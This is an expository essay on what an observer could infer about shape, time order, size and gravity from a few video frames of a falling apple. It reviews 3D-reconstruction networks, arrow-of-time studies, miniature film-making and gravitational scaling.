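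It is hard to calibrate a fixed webcam from its own video of a single apple. Only the apple's movement is useful, and the apple covers such a small part of the picture that differences like the one between 213 and 185 pixels become tiny. A lens that bends straight lines adds more unknowns.

### What more frames can't settle

Doubling every length in a scene, including the distances the camera moves, leaves every frame unchanged, for the same reason that the giant model apple matched the real one. This is called the scale ambiguity, and adding more frames does not remove it. The observer can learn that an apple's width is a tenth of the distance the camera moved, but finding that width in centimetres requires other information, such as a known acceleration.

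The frames also depend only on how the camera and the object move relative to each other. An apple turning in front of a fixed camera looks the same as a fixed apple with the camera, background and lamp all circling it together. titotal observed that nothing changed outside the red area, so either the apple turned or everything except the apple did. The first explanation takes fewer numbers to describe if the observer counts each object's movement separately.

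Objects that move independently make the scale ambiguity worse. If the camera moves past a garden while an apple falls, the observer can reconstruct both, but each has its own unknown scale. The apple could be small and close or large and further away. If it hides part of a tree, it must be in front of the tree, which gives an upper limit on its distance and size.

Small camera movements leave the depth of an object's relief almost undetermined, even when the camera is nearby. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels slides one centimetre past an apple one metre away and 8 centimetres wide, the apple's edge shifts 10 pixels, and its nearest point, which is 4 centimetres closer, shifts 10.4. A slight turn of the camera could also produce the shared 10-pixel shift, so only the 0.4-pixel difference is evidence of relief. A slide of two centimetres past an apple with half the relief would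 give nearly the same difference.

Objects that bend are even harder to reconstruct. For a rigid object, each new frame adds two measurements per point and only six unknowns for the whole object. If every point can move independently, each frame adds three unknowns per point, so the unknowns grow faster than the measurements. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore hold in *VGGT-Ω* that reconstructing a changing scene requires a statistical prior that limits how things can move. Older methods used hand-written limits, such as a rule that small patches stay rigid, which Wang and colleagues consider brittle. Grass in the wind violates Ullman's assumption of rigidity, so to reconstruct it an observer would need to have learned something about how grass moves.

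### Networks trained with labels

Neural networks can now estimate camera positions and depths from frames in a single step. Most of them learn from labels, which are positions and depths that people have measured or computed for the training pictures. *VGGT* (2025) describes one such network, from the University of Oxford and Meta. Given anywhere from one picture to hundreds, it returns the camera parameters, the depth of every pixel and the paths of points across frames in less than a second. According to *Frame-Consistent Feed-Forward 3D Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Unposed Images* (2026), VGGT was trained on labels rescaled to a standard size for each scene, so its outputs don't include absolute size either.

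Its successor, VGGT-Ω, had about 4 million labelled sequences and 18 million unlabelled videos to learn from. On scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, which contain moving characters, its largest version scored 79.1 out of 100 for camera accuracy, compared with 50.0 for VGGT. The score gives credit for errors below 30 degrees, with more credit for smaller errors. The model also estimated 93.5% of depths to within 25%, compared with 79.2% for VGGT. Most of this accuracy came from the labelled data. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of a smaller version's labelled training with unlabelled training, the average error in the position of reconstructed points fell only from 0.073 to 0.070.

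Many labels are themselves computed from ordinary frames. Wang and colleagues filtered about 40 million videos down to 800,000 sequences in several rounds. They computed the camera parameters with COLMAP, a program that matches points between frames and uses classical geometry to solve for the scene. A network trained on such labels is partly learning to imitate the geometry that people wrote into COLMAP.

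Some systems use fewer labels. *Self-Improving 4D Perception via Self-Distillation* (2026) and *PURE* (2026) start from a network trained with labels and improve it on unlabelled video. *Reliev3R* (2026) trains from scratch without labels that tie several views together, but still uses a weaker form of supervision. None of the three papers tests whether an observer could learn geometry from frames alone.

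### Networks trained on frames alone

*RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without any labels for cameras or depth. The model estimates a camera position for every frame in a set, builds an internal description of the scene from some of the frames, and uses that description to predict the other frames from their estimated cameras. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real frames.

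RayZer predicted the missing frames well but estimated the camera positions poorly. In *E-RayZer*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained an improved version of RayZer on DL3DV, a large collection of videos of real places. It estimated the cameras' relative position to within 5 degrees in 0.0% of cases and to within 30 degrees in 6.2%. Zhao and colleagues attributed these errors partly to the network taking a shortcut and interpolating each missing frame from its neighbours.

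RayZer had learned something about the real camera positions, in a distorted form. Jiang and colleagues used labels to train a small network to predict the camera's movement from RayZer's internal values. On DL3DV, this network estimated the camera's rotation to within 10 degrees in 47.6% of cases, compared with 39.3% for a similar network trained entirely with labels.

E-RayZer keeps RayZer's training method but describes the scene with 3D Gaussians, soft coloured blobs at definite positions in space, and projects them into each frame by a fixed rule. On DL3DV, it predicted frames slightly less well than RayZer but got 72.0% of the relative camera positions right to within 5 degrees. This comparison matters for an observer with little prior knowledge because RayZer predicted pictures well without placing them in real space, and people had to build projection into E-RayZer before it found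 the right geometry.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of VGGT on the same videos with labels, and it scored 79.6%. On eight collections that neither network had trained on, E-RayZer was more accurate on all eight at the 5-degree threshold and on four at 15 degrees. But when both trained on a mixture of seven collections, at 5 degrees VGGT was more accurate on all four collections tested.

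E-RayZer also needed to train on heavily overlapping frames before moving on to more widely spaced ones. Without this schedule, it scored only 4.0% on DL3DV. The usual schedule used a tool trained on three-dimensional labels to measure overlap, but a tool trained without them worked just as well, giving a score of 73.2%.

In *From None to All*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) present NAS3R, a network that starts from random values and estimates the focal length as well as the cameras and depths. Its score for camera accuracy, which counts errors below 10 degrees, rose from 51.0 with two frames to 61.0 with ten. NAS3R still assumes that the camera's optical axis meets the image at its centre, that the field of view is the same in both directions and that all frames share one focal length, so it estimates fewer camera settings than Faugeras and colleagues did.

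A newer network, described in *Rethinking Asymmetry in Self-Supervised 3D Geometry Learning* (Kang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), did better than both. It compares all the frames to estimate cameras and depths, but leaves the frames it has to predict out of the reconstructed scene. On DL3DV, it estimated 79.7% of relative camera positions to within 5 degrees, against 72.1% for E-RayZer in the same test. On NRGBD, a collection of indoor scenes that neither network had trained on, the figures were 81.5% and 61.5%.

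NRGBD also allows a rough comparison of depth with the labelled networks:

| System | Three-dimensional labels in training | Average depth error | Depths within 25% of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | Yes | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| VGGT-Ω, largest version | Yes, plus unlabelled video | 0.7% | 99.7% |
| E-RayZer | No | 9.5% | 90.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | No | 8.2% | 91.7% |

The gap doesn't measure the value of labels alone, because the tests used different selections of frames and the largest VGGT-Ω has 10 billion adjustable values, against 183 million in Kang and colleagues' network. When Kang and colleagues trained the same network both ways on the same data, a basic version without labels got 66.6% of camera positions on DL3DV right to within 3 degrees, compared with 50.8% with labels. At 10 degrees the results were nearly equal, at 91.7% without labels and 92.5% with them.

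These networks learn from thousands of videos, so they have prior knowledge that an observer with three frames would lack. On ScanNet, another indoor collection, Kang and colleagues' network estimated depth more accurately from one frame at a time (9.9% average error) than from ten together (12.5%). A single frame contains no movement to measure, so the network must rely on learned patterns in how rooms usually look. The ten-frame estimates were worse mainly where the network had computed the camera positions inaccurately.

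Kang and colleagues' network also assumes that the scene doesn't move. When they trained it on ordinary videos with moving people and cars as well, it learned to make the blobs on moving things nearly transparent. For crowded videos, the share of camera positions correct to within 5 degrees rose from 24.1% to 87.4%, although some of the gain may have come from seeing more varied camera movements. The people and cars were largely missing from the reconstructions, and a falling apple would probably be missing too.

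## Recovering the order and direction of time

Most of the geometry used to recover shape works just as well on shuffled frames, because it relates viewpoints and does not depend on when the camera was at each one. But the commenter who defended Yudkowsky's way of thinking also expected the observer to infer time from successive images. To do that fully, the observer would have to work out that the pictures form a sequence, which way it runs, and how much time passes between frames.

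An observer watching a live webcam can tell the order and direction of the frames if it remembers its input, because they arrive as the camera takes them. It cannot rely on arrival order when given a folder of unlabelled pictures or a recording that someone may have reversed.

### Putting shuffled frames in order

Pictures taken close together in time usually look alike. Archaeologists used a similar idea to date graves. Two graves that share many kinds of artefact probably come from the same period, so a chain in which neighbours share the most artefacts gives the chronological order. Mathematicians call this problem seriation, and *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (2018) describes a common way to solve it, called spectral ordering. Let S(i, j) be the similarity between frames i and j. The method gives each frame a number f(i), chosen to make the sum over all pairs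 of

S(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j))²

as small as possible. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares must add up to one, or the method could simply give every frame the same number. Similar frames get similar numbers, so sorting the numbers puts the frames in order.

Suppose frames P and R each have a similarity of 1 to frame Q and 0 to each other. The best numbers are 0.71 for P, 0 for Q and −0.71 for R, which puts Q in the middle. Changing the sign of every number leaves the sum the same, so the orders P, Q, R and R, Q, P fit equally well. Adding more frames doesn't help, because P is as similar to Q as Q is to P. This is why *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) defines seriation as recovering an order "up to reversal".

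*Generalized Laplacian in Spectral Seriation on Manifold Data* (2026) tested three versions of the method on 72 photographs of an object, taken from angles 5 degrees apart, and all three recovered the circular order without a mistake. But if someone throws an apple up and catches it, the apple passes each height twice, so the method would mix frames from the way up with frames from the way down. And if the apple moves further than its own width between frames, its images don't overlap, so comparing pixels can't distinguish a short jump from a long one. The observer would have to find the apple in each frame and compare positions instead.

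### Why a falling apple doesn't show the direction

Suppose three successive frames show an apple after it has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units. It moved 1 unit and then 3, so its acceleration is 2 units per frame squared. In reverse, the distances are 4, 1 and 0, so the apple moves −3 and then −1, and its acceleration is still 2. The reversed frames show an apple thrown upwards, slowing down until it reaches the top of its flight in the last frame.

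Reversing time changes the sign of a velocity but leaves an acceleration unchanged. *Time and its arrow* (2021) explains that Newton's laws of mechanics are time-reversal invariant, so if a motion obeys them, the same motion backwards does too. A longer film of the apple in flight would therefore have the same problem.

Reversing a clip of something speeding up gives a clip of something slowing down, with exactly the same frames. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ORDO* that if the two kinds of clip pair up in this way, an observer that sees the frames without their order can do no better than guess whichever kind is more common.

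Air resistance breaks the symmetry in principle, because it makes a falling apple speed up more slowly and a rising one slow down faster. But the effect is tiny: for a 200-gram apple 8 centimetres wide that has fallen 20 centimetres, air resistance is about 0.3% of the apple's weight. If the fall covers 20 pixels, the apple ends up about a hundredth of a pixel from where it would have been in a vacuum. The observer would also need a fourth frame to detect the effect.

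The direction becomes much clearer when the apple hits the ground and stops. The reversed film would show heat in the ground and the apple gathering itself to throw the apple into the air. *Fluctuation Theorems of work and entropy in Hamiltonian systems* (2016) treats this as a guessing game, in which someone watches a film and works out the probability that it is running forwards. If both directions are equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of forwards are

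e^(D/kT) to 1

where D is the energy lost as heat and kT is roughly the thermal energy of a single molecule, about 4 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The apple loses about 2 joules in a one-metre fall, so the exponent is about 5 × 10^20. For a system the size of a few molecules, the exponent can be close to zero, and the direction stays uncertain.

These odds apply to a player who knows the physics. An observer who doesn't know it could compare description lengths. A whole vase takes far fewer bits to describe than the exact positions and speeds of its fragments, so the shortest description of a breaking vase starts with the vase whole. If the film shows the fragments first, the observer needs only about one more bit to record that it runs backward.

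### Cues in ordinary videos

Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, tested whether software could tell if 180 YouTube clips were playing forwards or backwards. Uploaders had reversed 25 of them. The researchers wanted to study physics, so they left out clips in which knowledge of objects would reveal the direction, such as clips of vehicles driving forwards. They also left out computer graphics because the physics might not match the real world's, a rule that would have excluded titotal's computer-generated apple.

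Their best method divided the movement in each clip into small patches, matched every patch to one of 4,000 typical patterns and counted the patterns. A classifier learned which patterns were more common in forward clips. It scored each clip and its mirror image, then subtracted the scores of their time-reversed versions. Reversing a clip flipped the sign of its score, so the classifier couldn't always answer "forwards", which would have been right for 86% of the clips. It was right for 90%, 77% and 75% of the clips in three test sets. In one clip, the strongest evidence that it ran backwards was a splash closing up as a boy rose out of a pool.

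Another method used the fact that one movement often causes several, as when a cue ball scatters a pack of snooker balls, while several movements rarely merge into one. Counting such merges identified the direction of time correctly in 70% to 73% of clips.

The method that needed the least knowledge of the world tracked points and predicted each point's velocity from its previous two velocities. An error in the prediction suggests that something, such as a gust of wind, has just pushed the object. A push can affect later velocities but not earlier ones, so in a forward clip the errors should be unrelated to the velocities before them. An observer could use this test without recognising anything in the picture, but it worked poorly. It was right for four of the five clips with the clearest results, and for only 58 of 101 when Pickup and colleagues also accepted less clear results.

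### Signals from cameras and files

A video can also reveal its direction through features that have little to do with the events it shows. For example, compression that stores frames as changes to earlier ones could leave different traces in forward and reversed playback. To rule this out, Pickup and colleagues filmed 13 clips of rolling tennis balls with a camera that compressed each frame separately. Counting patterns and counting merges each gave the correct direction for 12 of the clips.

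*Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (Wei, Lim and colleagues, 2018) measured several of these signals with a neural network that received only the estimated movement of each pixel. On UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, the network correctly told forwards from backwards 98% of the time. But 46% of the videos had black borders, where compression had left faint patterns that changed differently forwards and backwards. Making the borders completely black reduced accuracy to 90%. The network had also learned camera operators' habits, such as zooming in and tilting down. For videos that could be stabilised, removing the camera's movement reduced accuracy from 88% to 75%.

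Compression mattered less than Pickup and colleagues had feared. Wei and colleagues took 16,900 shots with no compression between frames and used H.264, a common format, to compress copies of them in forward and reverse order. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59%, whichever version they used for training or testing.

They then removed borders and camera movement from two much larger collections. The table gives the percentage of clips each method classified correctly. People saw clips of the same length as those given to the network.

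| Test clips | Pickup and colleagues' pattern method | Network trained on Flickr | Network trained on Kinetics | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 of Pickup and colleagues' clips | 82% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Flickr (varied home videos and scenes) | 62% | 81% | 73% | 81% |
| Kinetics (human actions) | 59% | 71% | 79% | 83% |

The older method did much worse on clips not chosen for strong cues. The network trained on Flickr was right about 76% of 67 shots that Hollywood film-makers had deliberately reversed, compared with 80% for people. Another version, trained only on simulated billiards, was right about 85% of real tournament shots. Rendered scenes can therefore teach an observer about the direction of time if the program that makes them includes friction and collisions.

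### How people judge direction

People often fail to notice that a clip is running backwards. Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023), in *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*, showed ten people 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes in both directions. The viewers were wrong about 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. All ten thought a clip of three cats eating from a plate was running forwards, whichever way it was played.

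Everyone was right about 66 of the clips in both directions. The most helpful cues were people, animals or vehicles moving forwards, things falling or spreading out, and hands dividing or adding material. Movement by people, animals and vehicles helped significantly more than falling or spreading did. An observer new to the world would struggle to use that movement cue, because it wouldn't know that fish swim head first. Falling is also partly a learned cue, since Newton's laws allow snow to fly up to a roof, but people much more often see it slide off.

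Some cues also disappear if the frames are too far apart in time. In *Recognising the dynamic form of fire*, people could distinguish forward from reversed film of a fire, even when it was shown upside down, but they did no better than chance when the picture changed only every 100 milliseconds.

### Recent tests of AI models

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) gave 212 of the clearest clips from Hanyu and colleagues' collection to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and video in words. People had been right 89.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and GPT-5 56.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini scored highest, 61.1%, with the least reasoning. Showing GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of four raised its score by half a percentage point.

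Those models are now old, and later work traced much of the problem to how such systems pass video to the language model. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal values of V-JEPA, a network that processes many frames together. It scored 88.8% on the same clips, while classifiers attached to networks that mainly process frames one at a time scored about 50%. A full system scored 92.0% when it kept the time steps separate on the way to the language model, and 78.8% when it merged neighbouring steps. Their best system scored 98.1%, well above people. The researchers trained it on videos they had reversed at random, which avoided labelling by hand but assumed that the originals ran forwards.

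Luan and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model. A simple classifier using the model's internal values correctly identified whether an object was speeding up or slowing down 83% of the time, but the model itself answered correctly only 52% of the time. After training on 4,000 artificial clips, including many reversed pairs, it was right 90% of the time. Its score on TOMATO, a broader set of questions about motion, rose from 32.1% to 54.6%. Shuffling the test frames cut the new score to 25.6%, which is good evidence that the trained model was using their order.

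Some tests of video understanding don't provide such evidence. According to Matta and colleagues, *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) found that models' scores on standard tests hardly fell when the frames were shuffled or reversed.

Models, like people, also tend to assume that a video is playing forwards. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a reversed time-lapse of a construction site, which looks like a demolition. Models answered that the building was "being constructed". Six of the seven models tested on reversed clips tended to make this kind of error. A strong prior for forward playback is reasonable, since very few videos run backwards, but here it outweighed what the frames showed.

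### What three frames can establish

Three frames showing an apple after it has dropped 0, 5 and 20 pixels give one estimate of its acceleration, in pixels per frame squared. This estimate assumes that the frames are equally spaced in time, because an apple moving at constant speed would give the same pictures if the second interval were three times as long as the first.

The frames don't give the interval in seconds either. Suppose the apple is one metre from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The frames could then show it moving under Earth's gravity, filmed at about 31 frames per second, or under the Moon's, which is about a sixth as strong, filmed at about 13. More generally, slowing everything in a scene to half speed and halving the camera's frame rate leaves every frame unchanged, provided the shutter slows down too. This ambiguity is the temporal version of the scale ambiguity,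 and a longer film doesn't remove it.

An observer that knows how fast things usually move can still make a good guess at the time between frames. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) presents a network that uses only the frames to estimate how many of them correspond to one second of real time. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) tests similar estimates on 111 videos whose true playback speeds are known, and compares them with estimates from people, who adjusted each video's speed until the motion looked natural. The people, who had a lifetime of experience watching things move, took about 40 seconds per video. An observer that knew only the strength of gravity would also need the apple's real size or distance to work out the time between frames. If it knew that time instead, it could estimate the apple's size from its acceleration.

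## Estimating size from motion

The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's way of thinking expected the observer to guess the relative sizes of things, including its own input device, from how much the apple moves. Because of the scale ambiguity, geometry alone can't convert these relative sizes into metres. But everything near the Earth's surface falls with the same acceleration, about 9.81 metres per second squared, so an observer that knows this figure can use a falling object to estimate sizes in metres.

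### A ruler made of gravity

Suppose an apple falls straight down at a distance Z from a level camera that takes a frame every Δt seconds. If its speed at the first frame is v, it falls vΔt + ½gΔt² before the second frame and vΔt + 1½gΔt² between the second and third, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The difference is gΔt². The speed cancels, so it doesn't matter whether someone dropped the apple or threw it. If F is the focal length in pixels, the difference in the picture is

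gΔt²F/Z

At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves 1.09 centimetres (gΔt²) farther in each frame interval than in the one before. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the apple 2 metres away, that difference is about 5.4 pixels in the picture. An apple 8 centimetres wide is 40 pixels wide at that distance, about 7.3 times the difference. At 4 metres, both figures would halve and the ratio would stay the same. Zooming in doesn't change the ratio either, because it equals W/(gΔt²), where W is the apple's width.

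The observer therefore knows the apple's width in units of gΔt² without knowing how far away it is or what lens the camera has. To convert this to metres, the observer needs to know the strength of gravity and the frame rate. If it knows only that the apple is on Earth and that the frame rate is between 24 and 60 per second, the apple could be from 2 to 12.5 centimetres wide. On the Moon, at 30 frames per second, the same pictures would show an apple 1.3 centimetres wide.

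Three frames give a rough measurement. If each position is typically off by a quarter of a pixel, the difference is off by about 0.6 pixels, or 11%. Fitting a curve to ten frames cuts the error to about 0.4%. If the acceleration is constant, extra frames can therefore be worth having, up to a point.

### Miniatures in films

Film-makers use the same rule to make models look large. A brick takes 1.8 seconds to fall from a 16-metre tower, but only 0.45 seconds to fall from a 1:16 model of it. If the crew films the model at 96 frames per second and projects the film at 24, the brick takes 1.8 seconds on screen. Filming four times as fast makes gΔt² sixteen times smaller, which matches the model's scale. A contributor to the Cinematography Mailing List (2012) recommended this for a 1:16 model, to give it the correct speed and "weight".

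In general, the frame rate has to be multiplied by the square root of how many times smaller the model is than the real object. A quarter-size model, for example, needs 48 frames per second instead of 24 (Zwerman and Okun, 2012, *Visual Effects Society Handbook*). Gravity sets the speed only of things that fall or swing freely, so the crew has to set other speeds. The handbook gives the example of a one-sixth-scale car, which has to travel at 15 miles per hour to look like a real car doing 36.

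The trick also works in reverse. Model Ships in the Cinema's *Camera, Lighting and Lens* suggests playing a film's model-ship scene at three to four times normal speed, which makes the ship look as small as it really is. An observer that assumed the wrong frame rate would misjudge the size of an apple in the same way.

### Measuring people by their jumps

Bieler, Günel and colleagues (2019), in *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video*, tested the ruler on people. Someone who jumps may wave their arms about, but their centre of mass still follows a parabola while they are in the air. The method works as follows:

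1. A neural network finds 17 points on the body in each frame. The program averages them, weighted by the typical mass of each body part, to locate the centre of mass.
2. The program fits a parabola to the airborne part of the jump and reads the frame rate from the video file, which gives the acceleration in pixels per second squared.
3. Dividing 9.81 by this acceleration gives the number of metres per pixel.
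4. The program multiplies that by the person's height in pixels. The network finds noses and ankles instead of the top of the head and the heels, so the program adds 17% to the distance between them.

For example, if the centre of mass accelerates at 2,450 pixels per second squared, then each pixel represents 4 millimetres and a person 450 pixels tall is 1.8 metres tall.

Bieler and colleagues filmed 12 people jumping on the spot at 4 and 7 metres from the camera, and took the median estimate for each person.

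| Method | Average error in height |
|---|---|
| Gravity, fitting the whole jump | 3.9 cm |
| Neural network judging from appearance | 6.5 cm |
| Guessing the average height for everyone | 8.1 cm |
| Gravity, using only the highest and last points of the jump | 15.5 cm |

In the last row, the gravity method that relied on two positions did worse than guessing, which is discouraging for an observer with three frames. The problem was locating the body, because the two gravity methods did almost equally well with a tennis ball, which is easy to locate. When the ball was filmed at 120 frames per second from up to 4 metres away, its estimated diameter was off by less than a centimetre. Even the full method overestimated one woman's height by 13.2 centimetres, and its average error was 18.9 centimetres for slow running, in which the feet leave the ground only briefly.

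Bieler and colleagues point out that the method measures only heights. If the camera looks down at 30 degrees, a standing person and a vertical fall both look 13% shorter, so the errors cancel. A round apple looks just as wide, but its fall looks shorter, so an observer that ignored the tilt would overestimate the apple's size by about 15%. The camera also has to stay still, and the video has to show real gravity, which generated videos often don't.

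People gave this program the strength of gravity, the frame rate, the masses of body parts and a network that recognises bodies. An observer new to the world would have much less information.

### Whether people use the ruler

People might judge size this way without thinking, since they have spent their lives under the same gravity. In *Gravitational Acceleration as a Cue for Absolute Size and Distance*, Hecht, Kaiser and colleagues (1994) showed people simulations of a ball rising and falling, and asked which of three balls it was and how far away it was. The answers were better than chance but less accurate than the motion allowed.

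*Gravitational acceleration as a cue for absolute size and distance?* (Hecht, Kaiser and Banks, 1996) reports five experiments in which people were much more sensitive to a thrown ball's average speed than to its pattern of acceleration. Hiding the top of the flight, where the ball turns round, made hardly any difference. Average speed is a poor substitute for acceleration because it also depends on how hard someone threw the ball.

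One likely reason is that people are bad at seeing acceleration. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2021) reviews studies that found an object's speed has to change by about 20% before people notice. A dropped apple easily passes that threshold, but measuring its acceleration by eye is much harder than noticing it.

People's internal estimate of gravity also seems to be imprecise. *Determining mean and standard deviation of the strong gravity prior through simulations* uses errors in a timing task to estimate its standard deviation at about 2.1 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the true value of gravity. Since estimated size is proportional to assumed gravity, someone who measured the motion perfectly would still be unsure of the ball's size by about a fifth.

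People estimate size from motion better when the movement is familiar. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people had to place a simulated walking animal at the right depth in a scene. They usually chose the depth at which its movements fitted Earth's gravity. Legs swing roughly like pendulums, and a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, so an animal that steps half as often as another should be about four times as large. If both look the same height in the picture, the larger one should also be four times as far away.

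Catching a ball is the reverse problem, because the catcher often knows the ball's size and must estimate when it will arrive. Aguado and López-Moliner simulated balls with nine possible flight times. A program that used only the ball's apparent size, angle of elevation and rate of climb did slightly better than chance at picking the right flight time. It did substantially better when it also used the correct gravity and ball size. In *The predictive outfielder*, a later test under altered gravity, people expected larger balls to arrive earlier than they did, and balls under stronger gravity to arrive later than they did. They would make these errors if they assumed a standard ball and Earth's gravity.

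### The size of the camera

The ruler can measure the apple and anything else at a known depth relative to it. The commenter also expected it to work for the camera, which isn't in the picture. Focus blur is the best way to measure part of the camera.

Suppose the camera is focused on the apple, and a tiny lamp is visible very far behind it. The lamp's rays are nearly parallel, so those that enter the lens form a beam that is as wide as the lens opening, even where it passes the apple. In the picture, the lamp is a blurred disc as wide as the lens opening would look at the apple's distance. If the apple is 40 pixels wide and the disc is 20, the lens opening is half as wide as the apple. By the gravity ruler, the opening's width is about 3.7 times gΔt², or 4 centimetres on Earth at 30 frames per second.

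This supports the commenter's claim, but only for a camera with a wide lens opening. An opening one millimetre wide would make a disc half a pixel across, too small to distinguish from an ordinary point of light. The observer must also know that the lamp is small and distant, since a large lamp in focus could look the same. Bieler and colleagues note that blur in a single picture can suggest which things are nearer, but measuring real scale from blur takes a series of pictures at different focus settings or a special camera.

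Film-makers have to hide this cue when they photograph miniatures. The same lens opening is larger relative to a model car than to a real one, so it blurs much more of the scene. One contributor to the Cinematography Mailing List calculated that a 50-millimetre lens would need a setting of f/45 to keep a one-twelfth-scale car as sharp as a real one. The f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the opening, so the opening would be only 1.1 millimetres wide. Such a narrow opening lets in so little light that the scene needs extra lamps, and No Film School's *3 Key Aspects to Keep in Mind When Filming Miniatures* warns that these can damage the model.

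The camera's position can also limit its size. Another contributor to the Cinematography Mailing List was advising on a 1:22 model train. To imitate a camera three feet above the ground, the centre of the lens had to be about one and five-eighths inches up, which is hard with a lens four inches wide. An observer that works out the height of its viewpoint can therefore put an upper limit on the width of its lens, because a lens resting on the ground can't be wider than twice the height of its centre. The limit doesn't hold if the shot uses a mirror or a hole in the set, and film crews use both.

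If the camera moves, the apple's shift between frames (parallax) shows how far the camera moved, measured in apple widths. Focus blur is parallax across the lens, since each part of the opening gives a slightly different view of the scene and the sensor adds these views together. Neither cue gives the size of the sensor or the camera's case. A camera whose sensor was twice as wide and twice as far behind an opening of the same width would take the same picture.

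### What the fall says about gravity

The ruler needs only the fact that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. Newton's law goes much further, because it says that all masses attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is now the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. titotal argued that a video of two falling apples would count against this law for an observer that didn't know about the Earth. The apples accelerate in the same direction at the same rate, and show no sign of moving towards each other.

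titotal's example has two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, close to the figure in the post. Dividing by 0.1 kilograms gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, whereas the post gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which is more than ten times too small. With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, about ten times as far as the post says. They would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days.

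Even after the correction, the apples would move too slowly to help the observer. With the camera still two metres away, one pixel covers 2 millimetres, so an apple would have to float undisturbed for more than three hours to move one pixel towards the other. By the post's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the eighteenth century, but he needed a delicate balance, a very heavy ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

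titotal listed several other explanations for the fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground. They might also simply accelerate unless something stops them. The apple's mass isn't visible either. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away, and titotal thought that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counted heavily against this.

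Some readers thought that this treated the planet hypothesis too harshly. The observer has no reason to think that the world ends at the edge of the picture, and once it considers attraction between masses, a huge mass below the frame is a natural guess. The readers are right that a large number can have a short description. Writing the exponent 25, for example, takes only five bits. But the observer also has to state the law of attraction, and the result predicts the three frames no better than a constant force from the ground does. The planet is a reasonable hypothesis to keep, but these frames give no reason to rank it first.

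Another commenter defended the r² in Newton's law. In three dimensions, an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance, because it covers the surface of a growing sphere. titotal agreed that an inverse-square law would be worth considering, but asked what in the frames showed that gravity varied with distance at all. Moving one metre closer to the Earth's centre strengthens gravity by only about one part in three million, so a webcam video of a falling apple can't show the difference.

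A commenter and titotal also disagreed about whether Newton's theory should be the default. The commenter argued that general relativity predicts almost the same force in everyday conditions, and that an observer fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces might find it comparably simple. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating a falling apple would skip both theories and program a constant downward acceleration. The commenter thought titotal was confusing how easy a law is to compute with how short it is to state. The objection is fair, since description length ignores running time. But a constant acceleration is also shorter to state than either theory, so titotal's conclusion about three frames still holds.

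The effects that distinguish the two theories are far too small for a webcam to detect. titotal mentions the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight that grazes the sun. That starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which would shift a star by less than a hundredth of a pixel in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

Still, the possibility of a spaceship slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein started from the idea that, in a small enough region, gravity and the acceleration of a spaceship have the same effects. An observer that saw different objects fall at the same rate, and considered that it might be in an accelerating spaceship, would have one of the ideas behind general relativity. It would still lack special relativity, which Einstein developed from electromagnetism and the constant speed of light.

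Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass has a similar problem. titotal accepted that an observer could model grass as thin sheets under a downward force and get shapes like those in the picture. But the bend depends on the ratio of the blade's weight to its stiffness. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend the same way, so the picture can't show how strong the force is.

### Laws of motion from raw video

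An observer with many videos could do better at finding laws of motion, as opposed to their causes. Schmidt and Lipson's program at Cornell needed people to supply positions and velocities. Udrescu and Tegmark automated that step in *Symbolic Pregression* (2020). They simulated videos of a rocket moving across a fixed background with no force, under uniform gravity, in a magnetic field, or under one of two spring-like forces. For each kind of motion, they made 100 to 150 flights of about 30 frames each and gave their program only the pixels.

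One part of their neural network compressed each frame into a few numbers, another rebuilt the frame from those numbers, and a third predicted the next frame's numbers from those of the previous two. Training minimised

L = L(reconstruction) + αL(prediction) + βL(nonlinearity) + γL(acceleration)

where α, β and γ set the importance of the last three terms. The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding and predicting frames, and the other two penalise complicated rules of motion. Without these penalties, the network could use badly distorted coordinates and still predict perfectly. If it recorded the cube of the rocket's position, for example, a rocket moving at a steady speed would seem to accelerate.

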